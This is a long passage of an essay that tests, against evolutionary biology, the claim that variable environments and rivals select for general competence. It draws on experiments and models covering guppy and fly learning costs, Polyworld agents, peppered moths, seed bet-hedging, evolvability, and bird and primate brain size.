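Kotrschal and colleagues (2013), in *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy*, bred guppies for brains that were large or small for their bodies. Weighing a guppy's brain requires killing the fish, so they let pairs breed first, then dissected the parents and chose which offspring to breed from. Large-brained females did better at a task that required learning to tell different numbers of symbols apart. But the large-brained fish had smaller guts and produced fewer young. Brains and guts both use a lot of energy, and the larger brains seem to have left less of it for the guts.

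*A Fitness Cost of Learning Ability in Drosophila melanogaster* (Mery and Kawecki, 2003) reports a different drawback in fruit flies bred for learning. In each generation, the flies had to learn which of two fruit-flavoured jellies had contained bitter quinine, then avoid laying eggs on that flavour once the quinine was gone. The selected lines became better learners, but their larvae did worse than larvae from unselected lines when competing for scarce food. Larvae don't lay eggs, so the drawback came with the capacity to learn rather than from using the trained skill.

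Both experiments raised learning ability within a modest number of generations, so the original animals already carried the necessary genetic variation. If better learning had no drawbacks, natural selection would probably have made it common long before. It had not, which suggests that the drawbacks outweighed the benefits where these animals' ancestors lived, although laboratory stocks may have spent many generations in conditions where learning is less useful than in the wild. The balance may differ in other habitats, and larger brains may bring a net benefit where conditions vary.

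### Help from hosts and stable surroundings

Nearly all of these simple reproducers rely on something else for the abilities they lost. Sukunaarchaeum presumably has a host to process nutrients for it, and Spiegelman's RNA had people to purify its enzyme. Lenski's bacteria had no host, but they got the same medium every day, at a constant temperature and without predators. A defender can therefore say that the claim was always about lineages that must deal with a varied and hostile world without such support.

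This reply has some force, since the squirrel in "Reward is enough" cannot live inside another animal that finds food for it. But an organism can be simple without living in a host. Several groups of free-living microbes with highly streamlined genomes flourish across the world's oceans. *Close spatial and metabolic association between heterotrophic and ammonia-oxidizing marine Nitrososphaerota* compares them with a group of marine archaea whose genomes are even smaller, at 0.97 million base pairs on average. As the title suggests, these archaea may depend on their neighbours to some extent. Still, a microbe in the sea has to cope with viruses, grazers and shortages without anything resembling a brain.

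Dependence is also a poor measure of incompetence. *E. coli* can make all its amino acids from glucose and a few salts, but humans have to get nine of them from food and so depend on plants and microbes to make them. Our ancestors lost chemical abilities while gaining the ability to plan a hunt. So the reply cannot exempt every lineage that depends on others without also exempting humans.

The claim also becomes circular if a "stable niche" means any situation in which an organism reproduces without general competence, because no simple organism could then count against it. To avoid this, a defender has to describe the circumstances without referring to the organism's competence, for example by how fast food sources change or how quickly rivals adapt, and then predict which lineages will become more capable.

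### Spreading away from a minimum

The defender seems to have better evidence in the history of life. The earliest organisms were single cells, and some of their descendants are mammals. If simple organisms reproduce so well, something must apparently have driven this increase in complexity.

Life began near the lowest complexity that a living thing can have, so lineages had little room to become simpler and much more room to become more complex. Random change alone would then make some of them more complex. The biologist John Maynard Smith called this explanation "obvious and uninteresting". *How evolution guides complexity* (Yaeger, 2009) reviews the long debate that followed, in which Stephen Jay Gould became the explanation's best-known advocate.

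Suppose 64 lineages start at level 1, the minimum. At each step, half of the lineages at every level move up by one and half move down by one, except that at level 1 the half that would move down stay where they are.

| Step | Level 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Average level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | | | | | | | 1.0 |
| 2 | 32 | 16 | 16 | | | | | 1.8 |
| 4 | 24 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 4 | | | 2.2 |
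| 6 | 20 | 15 | 15 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |

Maximum and average complexity both rise, although the rule does not favour it. The lowest level of complexity remains the most common, much as bacteria remain far more numerous than mammals.

The palaeontologist Daniel McShea calls this sort of trend "passive" and calls a trend "driven" when selection favours complexity. His models suggested that the two can be distinguished by the minimum complexity, which should rise in a driven trend because selection pushes simple lineages upwards too. The simplest organisms alive today are still single cells, which many biologists have taken as evidence for a passive trend.

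Yaeger doubts that the test is that decisive. McShea himself noted that a weakly driven trend may leave the minimum almost unchanged. Selection could also favour complexity among large animals without harming microbes, because the two hardly compete and large animals even give microbes new places to live. Yaeger also thinks that McShea's models make it too easy for whole lineages to leave the minimum, because they give simple and complex lineages the same risk of extinction. Microbes have enormous populations and are probably much harder to wipe out.

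The physicist Stephen Wolfram goes further than Gould in *A New Kind of Science*. He guesses that higher organisms are mostly the result of random mutations that added features without causing fatal flaws, and that the main systematic effect of selection is to make things simpler. He observes that viruses and protozoa already do very well by the standard of having as many offspring as possible. But the number of offspring a protozoan has, like plant biomass, is weak evidence about selection among apes.

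Yaeger used a simulated world called Polyworld to separate selection from random drift. Its agents see their surroundings as a row of pixels. Each agent's neural network controls whether it moves, turns, eats, mates or attacks. Acting uses energy, which an agent replaces by eating food or other agents. Offspring inherit a mixture of their parents' genes, with mutations, and the genes determine the layout of the network.

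Yaeger ran ten simulations of 30,000 time steps, or about 400 generations. He paired each original run with a control run in which behaviour had no effect on survival or reproduction. Whenever an agent died in the original, the program killed a random agent in the control, and whenever two agents bred in the original, it bred a random pair in the control. The paired runs therefore had the same number of births and deaths and similar amounts of mutation, but only the original had natural selection.

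He then measured the complexity of the agents' neural activity, using a score that is high when the parts of a network both specialise and share information. Complexity rose faster at first in the runs with selection, because the starting agents were too simple to keep their numbers up and better networks gave a real advantage. By about step 4,000 the difference was no longer statistically significant, and after step 7,000 average complexity was higher in the random runs. By then, the agents in the runs with selection had settled around the two patches of food, roughly in proportion to the amount in each. A good enough network had spread, and since most further mutations made it worse, selection held complexity roughly steady. In several runs a better network eventually appeared, and complexity rose again before levelling off.

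Yaeger had switched off the energy penalty for extra neurons and connections, so their energy use cannot explain the plateau. Greater complexity seems to have stopped being an advantage even when it required no extra energy.

He also bred agents directly for complexity. Their score reached about 0.9, against 0.25 to 0.35 in the other runs, but they did not look for food, and for part of the run most of them turned in tight circles. Evidently a brain can become more complex without the agent becoming more capable, so even a driven trend towards complexity would not show a trend towards competence.

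Yaeger concludes that selection can raise complexity, lower it or keep it stable, depending on circumstances. His runs show complexity rising and levelling off, and his evidence that it can fall is cave animals that have lost their eyes. Many such trends, added together across all of life, could look random even if selection were driving each of them. Gould may therefore be right about life as a whole while selection strongly favoured larger and more capable brains in a few lineages, including ours. Polyworld was a poor place for such a lineage to arise because the food always grew in the same two patches, and an agent that stayed near them and mated often had little to gain from a better brain.

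## What changing environments reward

The food in Polyworld never moved, but real environments change, sometimes enough to reverse the trait ranking within a human lifetime. The peppered moth is one of the best-documented cases. It rests on trees by day, where birds hunt it by sight. Most British peppered moths were once pale with black specks, which made them hard to see on clean bark. In the nineteenth century, soot from industrial cities darkened the trees, and a black form became common. The black form has declined rapidly since 1970 as the soot has cleared.

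Biologists long attributed both changes to birds, but by the 1990s many had begun to doubt the evidence. Earlier experimenters had pinned dead moths to tree trunks, or released so many live ones that birds may have hunted them unusually hard. Michael Majerus, a Cambridge geneticist, designed a larger experiment to answer these criticisms, but died before publishing the results. Cook, Grant and colleagues analysed them in *Selective bird predation on the peppered moth* (2012).

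Over six years Majerus released 4,864 moths in a one-hectare garden near Cambridge, never more than a dozen a night. He kept each moth overnight in a net sleeve around a branch and removed the sleeve before dawn. He counted any moth missing four hours after sunrise as eaten, since these moths rarely fly by day. In total, 963 of the 4,522 pale moths (21 per cent) and 100 of the 342 black ones (29 per cent) disappeared. Majerus saw birds take about a quarter of the missing moths.

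Cook and colleagues estimated that, after allowing for differences between years, a black moth was 91 per cent as likely as a pale moth to survive a day, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 84 to 97. Adult moths live for several days, so the disadvantage compounds. Among wild moths trapped nearby, the black form fell from 12 per cent in 2001 to 1 per cent in 2007.

Peter and Rosemary Grant recorded a quicker reversal among the medium ground finches of Daphne Major, a small island in the Galápagos. A drought in 1977 left mostly large, hard seeds, and birds with beaks deep enough to crack them survived best. Heavy rain in 1983 produced a glut of small seeds, and birds with smaller beaks then had the advantage.

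The favoured moths and finches already had a suitable colour or beak, and were no more versatile than the rest. A changing environment can therefore repeatedly reverse which traits are favoured without making organisms more competent. Whether it favours versatility depends on how the environment changes.

### Bad years and bad patches

Suppose a plant comes in two types. The specialist leaves 3 surviving offspring in wet conditions and 0.5 in dry ones, while the generalist leaves 1.5 in both. Whole years might alternate between wet and dry, or every year might have both wet and dry patches, with half of each type's seeds landing in each and the survivors mixing before they breed again. The table starts with 100 plants of each type and a wet year.

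| Year | Specialist, alternating years | Specialist, wet and dry patches | Generalist, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 300 | 175 | 150 |
| 2 | 150 | 306 | 225 |
| 4 | 225 | 938 | 506 |
| 10 | 759 | 26,939 | 5,767 |

Selection favors the generalist when whole years alternate between wet and dry, but it favors the specialist when wet and dry patches exist side by side, even though specialists meet the two conditions equally often in both cases.

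The difference arises because reproduction multiplies from one generation to the next but adds up within a generation. Over a wet year and a dry year, the specialist's numbers grow by a factor of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. This equals a steady yearly rate of √1.5, or about 1.22, which is the geometric mean of 3 and 0.5. The generalist's yearly rate is 1.5. With wet and dry patches, the specialist's yearly rate is the arithmetic mean, (3 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 1.75, because the survivors from both kinds of patch breed together.

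Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. I. Variable environments and uncertain returns on investment*, explains that a type's long-run growth depends partly on how correlated its members' luck is. If all members have bad luck in the same year, their average success varies as widely as each individual's does. If their luck is independent, good and bad luck largely cancel out within each generation. Long-run growth depends on the geometric mean, which is roughly the arithmetic mean minus the variance divided by twice the arithmetic mean, so shared risk lowers growth even when average success stays the same.

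How often each condition occurs also matters. If whole years vary, the specialist in the example wins in the long run if more than about 61 per cent of years are wet. If patches vary instead, it needs only 40 per cent of them to be wet. So a variable environment can still favour a specialist if good conditions are common enough, or if bad ones never affect the whole population at once.

Crowding can change the result again. The table assumes that each patch has room for all its survivors. If each patch instead supports a fixed number of adults, and wet and dry patches are equally common, a few specialists among many generalists would double their share in wet patches (3 ÷ 1.5) and drop to a third of it in dry ones (0.5 ÷ 1.5). That averages about 1.17, so they would spread. A few generalists among many specialists would halve their share in wet patches (1.5 ÷ 3) and triple it in dry ones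 (1.5 ÷ 0.5). That averages 1.75, so they would spread too. Since each type increases when rare, both persist.

The geometric mean also predicts what will evolve only under some conditions, and Frank thinks the slogan that selection maximises geometric mean fitness "misleads as often as it helps". *On geometric mean fitness* (Autzen and Okasha, 2022) explains that the geometric mean identifies the eventual winner in a very large population if the competing types grow without crowding. In a small population, a rare type's chance of taking over can be a better guide to what will evolve. Even in a large one, the eventual winner may spend a long time close to extinction. *Effective fitness under fluctuating selection with genetic drift* (Song and Zhang, 2023) shows that chance changes in gene frequency can make the geometric mean misleading, and proposes using the average change in frequency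 that selection causes instead.

### Ways of coping with change

The simplest response to change is adaptive tracking, in which a population evolves to match its new conditions, as the moths did. Tracking works well when each set of conditions lasts for many generations, but it always lags behind the change. *Variability in thermal and phototactic preferences in Drosophila* models fruit flies whose offspring inherit their parents' preferred temperature. By the time the population has adapted to a cool spring, summer has arrived. In most years the flies would do better if preferences varied at random, so that some flies always suited the season. Tracking did relatively better with the weather of 2010, when an unusually warm spring made the seasons more alike.

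A fixed generalist, like the plant that leaves 1.5 offspring whatever the weather, avoids the lag but sacrifices peak performance. If it sacrificed too much, leaving 1.2 offspring instead of 1.5, the specialist would win even when conditions alternated from one year to the next. The biologist Richard Levins used such trade-offs to explain why specialists exist, since without a trade-off, a type that did everything well would replace them. In his models, according to *The problem of mediocre generalists*, the outcome depends on the shape of the trade-off, whether conditions vary in space or time, and how finely they vary.

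A lineage can also spread its risks, which biologists call bet-hedging. Smith and colleagues give the example of an annual plant that sets no seed in a drought. If all its seeds germinate every year, the first drought ends the lineage, which does better if some seeds stay dormant in the soil.

Suppose a germinating seed leaves four seeds in a good year and none in a drought, half of all years are droughts, and dormant seeds always survive. If a fraction *g* of the seeds germinates each year, the population grows by a factor of 1 + 3*g* in a good year and 1 − *g* in a drought. The average of the two factors is 1 + *g*, which is highest when every seed germinates. But their product, which determines long-run growth, is highest when only a third do. The population then grows by about 15 per cent a year in the long run, although the average of the two factors is only 1.33, compared with 2 when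 every seed germinates.

In Smith and colleagues' model, the best fraction of seeds to germinate is even lower when judged by a new type's chance of establishing itself, because germinating more seeds makes numbers fluctuate more. The logic of bet-hedging is well established, but *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* (2020) notes that confirmed cases in the wild are still hard to find. A plant whose seeds germinate in different years may simply be unable to time them better.

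The plant could do much better with a reliable cue. If all its seeds germinated before good years and none before droughts, its numbers would double each year on average. This would be an example of plasticity, the ability of one genotype to produce different traits or behaviours in different conditions. But if every seed responded to the same cue and it was wrong once, the whole lineage would die. A plant with a moderately good cue therefore does best if the cue influences germination but some seeds still stay in reserve.

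*Evolutionary tipping points in the capacity to adapt to environmental change* (Botero, Weissing and colleagues, 2014) models how the speed and predictability of change affect which response evolves. The virtual organisms in the model could adjust their insulation, for example by growing a thicker coat. The Southeast Climate Adaptation Science Center's *environmental tipping points key to predicting extinctions* (2014) describes the results as a set of zones, each with a different response that worked best. Reversible plasticity did well when temperatures were highly predictable, even if they changed rapidly.

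A later simulation, *Evolution of anticipatory effects mediated by epigenetic changes*, found that some form of plasticity consistently evolved when environmental change was fast enough and at least moderately predictable. *Adaptive and nonadaptive plasticity in changing environments* concludes from simulations that plasticity is particularly important for species with few offspring per female, such as many birds and mammals. Prolific species can often rely on genetic change instead, because they can lose most of their young in each generation and still recover.

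Most plastic responses rely on a cue meaning the same thing from one generation to the next, a limitation that learning can overcome. Some seeds germinate after heavy rain because rain meant a good season for their ancestors. If rain came to mean something else, the response would be harmful until the genes changed. An animal that learns can work out within its own lifetime what a cue means now. Learning is most useful when conditions differ between generations but stay the same long enough within a life for the animal to use what it has learned. It doesn't help when conditions change daily, because what the animal learned the day before no longer applies. An inherited response is better when conditions never change, since the animal avoids the time and mistakes that learning involves.

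Only some of these responses have much to do with general competence. Tracking changes which individuals are common, and bet-hedging changes how varied they are, but neither requires any individual to handle more than one situation. A fixed generalist may succeed just because it has a thick shell. Plasticity involves detecting conditions and responding to them, which is the sort of ability the environmental complexity thesis describes, but a plant whose only plastic response is to rain is not versatile. Learning can come closer to general competence if an animal can apply it to many kinds of problems.

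### Microbes in varied conditions

Microbes breed fast enough for experimenters to vary the environment and watch the result. In a 2002 review of such experiments, the biologist Rees Kassen found that constant conditions tended to produce specialists and that conditions varying over time tended to produce generalists. Variation in space was better than variation over time at keeping several types in one population, as expected from the example with crowded patches.

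*What is adaptation by natural selection?* describes an experiment in which the environment varied across space. Paul Rainey and Michael Travisano grew the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* in flasks that they either shook or left standing. The standing flasks developed different conditions in different places, and the bacteria in them rapidly diversified into types that preferred different parts of the flask. Bacteria in the shaken flasks did not diversify in this way. The more varied environment favoured several specialists instead of one versatile type.

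Organisms that can live in many environments do not always perform much worse in each one. In *Ecological strategies shape the insurance potential of biodiversity*, bacterial strains that grew in many environments were often the best performers in each of them, though the researchers caution that their isolation method might have favoured such strains. Lenski's bacteria improved on many foods while living on glucose, which also suggests that a lineage may become broader without a trade-off.

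The simulations in *Trade-offs drive resource specialization and the gradual establishment of ecotypes* help explain why results differ. Generalists evolved and diversity fell when there were no trade-offs, but the population divided into specialists when there were, especially if the trade-offs were strong and resources were scarce.

Theory does not always predict the results of particular experiments, though. *Evolution of thermal tolerance and phenotypic plasticity* reports a selection experiment with slow, predictable temperature cycles, which theory predicted populations would track. Instead, half of the populations adapted to the extreme heat and half to a milder temperature. The researchers suggest that the temperature swings may have been too large and too quick, relative to the organisms' generation time, for populations to track them.

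A microbe that counts as a generalist in these experiments can grow on several foods or at several temperatures. These are a small number of conditions that its population has already encountered. The competence claim also requires success in unfamiliar conditions, which constant change might favour by making lineages better at evolving.

### Evolving to evolve faster

Biologists call a lineage's capacity to produce useful new variation its evolvability. In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon tested how changing tasks affect evolvability by evolving simulated electronic circuits with four inputs. In one task, a circuit had to give a signal when exactly one of the first two inputs was on and exactly one of the last two was on. In the other, it had to give a signal when either condition held. Both tasks involve the same two comparisons and differ only in how the circuit combines the results.

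When the task stayed the same, the circuits became tangled, with no clear division of labour. When the task alternated every 20 generations, the circuits evolved separate parts for the two comparisons and another part to combine them. A few mutations in the combining part could then switch the circuit between tasks. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, add that switching between tasks that share sub-problems can make evolution much faster than keeping the task constant.

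Changing tasks are neither necessary nor sufficient for such modular structure. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, evolved modular networks just by penalising connections, and these networks were also more evolvable. Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013), in *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, found that how mutations alter connections can determine whether modules appear. In *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, which simulated hosts and parasites, the target kept alternating but modularity did not increase.

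Even where the effect occurs, each of Kashtan and Alon's circuits performs one task at a time and needs mutations before it can perform the other. The population adapts to change over generations without any individual circuit becoming more versatile.

Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025) demonstrated something similar in living bacteria. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes how they forced populations of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* to switch repeatedly between two states. A lineage that failed to switch in time died out, and the experimenters replaced it with a copy of a successful one. Eventually one lineage evolved a short, repetitive stretch of DNA in a regulatory gene. Cells easily make mistakes when copying repeats, so this stretch mutated very often, and the mutations switched the bacteria back and forth between the two states.

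The experiment shows that selection can favour evolvability without foresight, because lineages that quickly produce the right mutants outlast those that don't. But the switch helps only with the two states that the bacteria had already encountered many times.

*Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* (Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues, 2024) reports both kinds of preparation in self-replicating computer programs. Some programs evolved genomes in which mutations often produced traits suited to environments their ancestors had met, so they could readapt to those environments quickly. Higher mutation rates also evolved, which helped programs adapt to entirely new environments. A high mutation rate is general only in the sense that it produces more of every kind of variant, including harmful ones, and it gives the individual program no new way to solve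 a problem.

Changing environments also do not reliably produce evolvability. *The variability of evolvability* reports simulations in which evolvability evolved in some cases but not in others, depending on how genes affected fitness. In some runs, populations instead evolved plasticity. A single genotype could develop either of the two patterns that the alternating environments favoured, which gave each individual more breadth.

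### Brains in variable habitats

The cognitive buffer hypothesis holds that large brains evolve in variable environments because, for example, a bird that can solve new problems is less likely to starve when its usual food disappears. *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds* reports a broad association between environmental variation and brain size, which supports the hypothesis, although variation explained little of the difference in brain size in some lineages.

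Grouse are one conspicuous exception. They live through severe and unpredictable northern winters with some of the smallest brains, relative to body size, of any birds. Fristoe and Botero (2019), in *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats*, asked whether such exceptions were statistical noise. They sorted 1,280 non-migratory species into six climatic regions, from warm and stable to cold and variable, and compared the brain sizes in each region with 10,000 random samples drawn from all the species.

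In most of the world, relative brain size followed roughly a bell curve, with medium brains the most common. In the regions with the harshest and least predictable winters, both large and small brains were more common than in the random samples, and medium brains were almost absent. Migratory birds that breed in the same regions did not show this gap. These birds leave before winter, so Fristoe and Botero concluded that the winters probably caused the gap.

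The large-brained residents include species that store food, forage in groups or switch between ways of finding it. They need nutritious food and can raise only a few young at a time. The small-brained ones live on buds, twigs and conifer needles, which remain available under snow but require a large gut that uses a lot of energy. Their large bodies lose heat slowly and can store more fat, and they lay many eggs, so their numbers recover after a bad winter.

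Fristoe and Botero suggest that a medium-sized brain is a poor compromise, too small to solve the problems of winter but using enough energy to leave less for a big gut and many eggs. They did not test this explanation directly, and relative brain size only roughly indicates what a bird can do. Still, the pattern fits the worked examples. The same variable habitat rewards two different responses, and only the more common one depends on cognitive ability.

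A variable habitat may contain many large-brained birds because it favoured larger brains or because birds that already had large brains could move in and survive, so a claim about where the trait evolved needs further evidence. Fristoe and Botero cite earlier work that supports the second explanation. It found that large-brained groups such as crows, owls and woodpeckers evolved under fairly stable conditions and later colonised variable regions. They suspect that small-brained birds likewise already had their kind of gut and large clutches when they arrived from the tropics.

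It is less clear why the brains grew larger in the first place. Hardie and Cooney (2022), in *Sociality, ecology and developmental constraints predict variation in brain size across birds*, compared 1,886 species and found that brain size was strongly associated with how developed the chicks are at hatching and how the adults find food. They infer that foraging methods that require complex movements favoured larger brains.

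## What rivals and companions reward

Predators, prey and competitors change in response to one another, unlike a winter, which does not become harsher because grouse have evolved to survive it. Success against other organisms can therefore make an organism's next problem harder. The palaeontologist Leigh Van Valen called this idea the Red Queen hypothesis in *A New Evolutionary Law* (1973), after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can just to stay where she is.

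Van Valen found from fossils that, within a given group of organisms, old genera and families were about as likely to die out as recent ones. If lineages had been steadily adapting to a fixed world, the older ones should have been safer. He suggested that each species' gain makes conditions worse for the species around it, so none stays ahead for long. Other explanations are possible, such as disasters that strike old and new lineages alike. Extinction rates are also weak evidence about what individual animals had to be able to do.

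The competence claim's third premise, that rivals keep improving, comes from the Red Queen. But a rival's improvement may require a new ability or only more of an old one.

### Poisonous newts and resistant snakes

Rough-skinned newts in western North America contain tetrodotoxin, the poison found in pufferfish. It blocks the channels that let sodium into nerve and muscle cells, which can paralyse a predator and stop its breathing. Some newts contain enough to kill a person. In many places, common garter snakes eat them anyway, because a few changes in the snakes' muscle sodium channels prevent the toxin from binding tightly.

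Suppose the newts in a valley each carry 10 units of toxin and a snake can tolerate 12, so it can eat any newt it catches. If the newts evolve to carry 15 units, the same snake can eat none of them. Selection then favours snakes that tolerate 18 units, until the newts reach 20. Snakes keep needing more resistance, but they never need a different kind of ability.

Hanifin, Brodie and Brodie (2008), in *Phenotypic Mismatches Reveal Escape from Arms-Race Coevolution*, compared newts and snakes from sites along the Pacific coast. The newts' toxicity and the snakes' resistance roughly matched at most sites. At up to a third they did not, and in every mismatch the snakes were ahead. Where snakes can safely eat even the most poisonous newt, a little extra toxin no longer protects a newt from them, so the contest can stall. High resistance also tends to make snakes crawl more slowly.

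Some researchers have expected arms races to make hosts more complex, because hosts must respond to a wider range of challenges as parasites find new ways to attack. Miconi (2008), in *Evolution and complexity*, objects that this argument assumes only complexity can deal with complexity. In computer simulations of coevolution, simple opponents often defeat sophisticated ones by exploiting a single weak point. Competitors may also settle into mediocre strategies that none of them has any reason to abandon, or cycle repeatedly through the same strategies.

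Miconi also discusses a more abstract argument by the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen. Other things being equal, an organism that can survive situations A, B and C is fitter than one that can survive only A and B. According to Ashby's law, controlling a greater variety of disturbances requires a greater variety of responses. Heylighen concludes that selection should make organisms more complex.

Miconi replies that beetles are simpler than chimpanzees but can probably survive in more situations, because an organism can ignore many disturbances instead of counteracting them. He accepts that particular arms races have increased complexity and gives the primate brain, which he attributes to social pressures, as one example.

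### Life in a group

The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey argued in *The Social Function of Intellect* (1976) that social pressures favored intelligence. He was puzzled that apes do so well on laboratory problems when finding food in the wild seems to demand much less of them. He suggested that their hardest problems come from one another. An ape depends on its companions for protection and for much of what it learns, but it also competes with them for food, rank and mates. It has to anticipate what they will do while they try to do the same. Humphrey compared this to chess, where each move changes the problem the other player faces.

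This is now usually called the social intelligence hypothesis. It describes a rivalry unlike the one between newts and snakes, because a companion can change its tactics within an afternoon. An inherited response cannot change that quickly, so an animal that learns has an advantage. But the resulting skills might be purely social. The hypothesis supports the competence claim only if living with others also makes animals better at problems that don't involve companions.

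Some of the most relevant evidence comes from wild Australian magpies, which live in stable groups that defend territories. Ashton, Ridley and colleagues (2018), in *Cognitive performance is linked to group size and affects fitness*, tested 56 adults from 14 groups of 3 to 12 birds. The magpies had to reach cheese inside a transparent tube by going to an open end instead of pecking at the wall. They also had to learn which of two shades of lid covered food, relearn this when the researchers swapped the shades, and remember which of eight wells contained food.

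Magpies from larger groups did better on all four tasks. Birds that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single underlying score accounted for about 65 per cent of the variation in the results. Since the tasks involved no other magpies, this is the sort of general benefit that would support the competence claim. Among 22 females, those with higher scores raised more young to independence, regardless of group size.

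Young magpies' performance was not linked to group size 100 days after they left the nest, but was strongly linked to it at 200 and 300 days. Ashton and colleagues take this as a sign that growing up in a large group helps develop a bird's abilities. If so, the differences between groups may come from experience rather than genes. The breeding results suggest that selection could favour better performance, but better performance would evolve only if some of the variation were heritable.

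Nobody moved magpies between groups, so some other feature of large groups might explain the results. The 56 birds also came from only 14 groups. Ashton and colleagues found no sign that body size, fear of new objects or the rate at which adults fed their young was responsible. Smulders (2018), in *Smarter through group living?*, asks whether the common factor is cognitive, since differences in motivation, such as how much a bird wants the cheese, could also affect all four tests.

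Later work on magpies in the same area, by some of the same researchers, gives partial support. Speechley, Ashton and colleagues (2025), in *Social Interactions Are Related to Cognitive Development in Western Australian Magpie Fledglings*, found that young birds in larger groups learned the lid task in fewer trials at 300 days, but not at 100 or 200. Those that received aggression from more group members also learned faster at 300 days. By contrast, *Aggressive interactions influence cognitive performance in Western australian magpies* (2024) reports that adults involved in aggression with more group members did worse, although those that received aggression more often in the breeding season did better.

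Magpies also have rivals outside the group. Blackburn, Ashton and colleagues (2026), in *Extragroup interactions are not related to cognitive performance in a group-living passerine*, watched 89 adults for a total of about 430 hours and recorded their encounters with other groups and other species. Neither kind of encounter was clearly related to performance on four food-based tasks. However, birds that had more encounters with rival groups showed a larger difference between their reactions to recordings of one stranger and their reactions to recordings of three strangers singing together.

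Frequent contests may teach magpies to judge how many rivals they face, or birds that judge numbers well may enter more contests. Either way, the link was with a skill useful in contests, not with problem-solving in general. Blackburn and colleagues also cite evidence from these magpies that physical and social cognition are separate domains, which makes it less likely that a single general ability explains how well a magpie deals with both lids and companions.

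### Diet, company and primate brains

Comparisons between species can reveal patterns that took millions of years to evolve, but they usually rely on brain size as a rough measure of ability. Researchers also have to allow for common ancestry. If two closely related monkey species inherited their large brains from the same ancestor, they are not independent pieces of evidence.

Earlier comparisons found that primates in larger groups tend to have a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain. DeCasien, Williams and Higham tested this with a much larger sample of primates and more recent family trees in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (2017). After allowing for body size and ancestry, they found that diet predicted brain size, but several measures of social life, including group size, did not. Fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters. DeCasien describes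 the pattern more broadly in *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, saying that species that eat fruit or animal protein have larger brains than those that eat mostly leaves.

The result does not show why diet matters. Fruit ripens in different places at different times, so finding it may require a good memory. It also provides more usable energy than leaves, which could support a larger brain that evolved for some other reason. Or a species may have evolved a large brain first, which then helped it live on fruit.

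Other analyses, including *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022), have found a role for both factors. *Why big brains?* reports that diet had the most consistent association with primate brain size, but that two measures of sociality were also linked to whole-brain volume.

Some of the disagreement may arise because studies use different measures of brain size. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* (Shultz and Dunbar, 2022) reviewed 44 published analyses. Sociality was consistently associated with absolute brain size and neocortex size, while diet was associated with brain size relative to the body. The paper's causal analysis also suggests that neocortex size predicts group size. If so, large brains may allow animals to live in large groups, whatever made the brains large to begin with.

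Recent studies of other animals also disagree with one another. *Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes* (2025) supports the social hypothesis by comparing wild fish within a species. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about the group that includes octopuses and squid. Direct tests of ability can also fail to support the hypothesis. *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind* (2025) found that macaque species with very different social styles were similarly good at tracking what others know or perceive.

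These results are evidence against the claim that living with rivals is the main reason for large brains in every lineage, but weaker evidence against the claim that it mattered in some, including ours.

### A model of the human brain

Human evolution happened once, and nobody can rerun it with a different diet or smaller groups. In *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, González-Forero and Gardner (2018) instead built a mathematical model to calculate what brain and body sizes would evolve under different conditions.

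Each individual in the model is a female who divides her energy between growing her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Her brain uses some of its energy to learn and remember skills, which she uses to obtain more energy by meeting four kinds of challenge. González-Forero and Gardner tried many mixtures of these challenges and looked for the one that produced adults most like modern humans.

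| Challenge | Example | Share in the best fit |
|---|---|---|
| Alone against nature | Finding or processing food alone | 60% |
| With a partner against nature | Foraging together | 30% |
| Against another individual | Manipulating a companion | About 0% |
| With a partner against another pair | Competition between groups | 10% |

The best mixture of challenges produced an adult brain of about 1.3 kilograms, close to the real figure. Raising the share of cooperative challenges made brains smaller, because an individual could rely on her partner's skills and put less energy into her own. Competition between individuals sometimes produced larger brains, but in bodies smaller than ours.

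Arms races in the model could also collapse. When competitors have large brains, obtaining energy becomes so difficult that an individual gains little from growing a larger brain or body and does better to reproduce early. Competition can therefore lead to the loss of large brains, much as Turner and colleagues' jellyfish may lose their senses.

González-Forero and Gardner chose the shares in the table because they gave the closest match to human brains and bodies, so the shares are not measurements of how our ancestors spent their time. In a follow-up, *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025) acknowledge that they know of few data that could test the predicted mixtures. They also compare the model with fossils and find that it gives plausible final sizes for several human species, but that some of the paths to those sizes are unrealistic. For example,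 the modelled brain of *Homo habilis* swings between about 400 and almost 1,000 grams.

More surprisingly, the follow-up found that the model's large brains evolved as a by-product. McElreath (2018), in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, had commented that growing such a brain keeps human children small, vulnerable and unproductive for longer, so large brains must have evolved because they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. In the model, however, survival is constant and fertility depends only on the number of mature egg follicles, so a larger brain gives no advantage if the number of follicles stays the same. Larger brains evolve because selection for follicles also changes how the rest of the body develops.

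"By-product" may be misleading, because individuals still use skills to get the energy they need to grow. A brain that provides energy for reproduction seems to contribute to fitness in the ordinary sense, even if the direct effect in the mathematics comes from the follicles.

A more serious limitation for the competence claim is that the model treats skill as a single quantity used to obtain energy. In the model, a companion can help someone win a mate or rise in rank only through food. The model also does not distinguish deep knowledge of one thing from the ability to solve many kinds of problems. It gives some reason to doubt that rivalry enlarged the human brain, but it cannot show what made human abilities broad.

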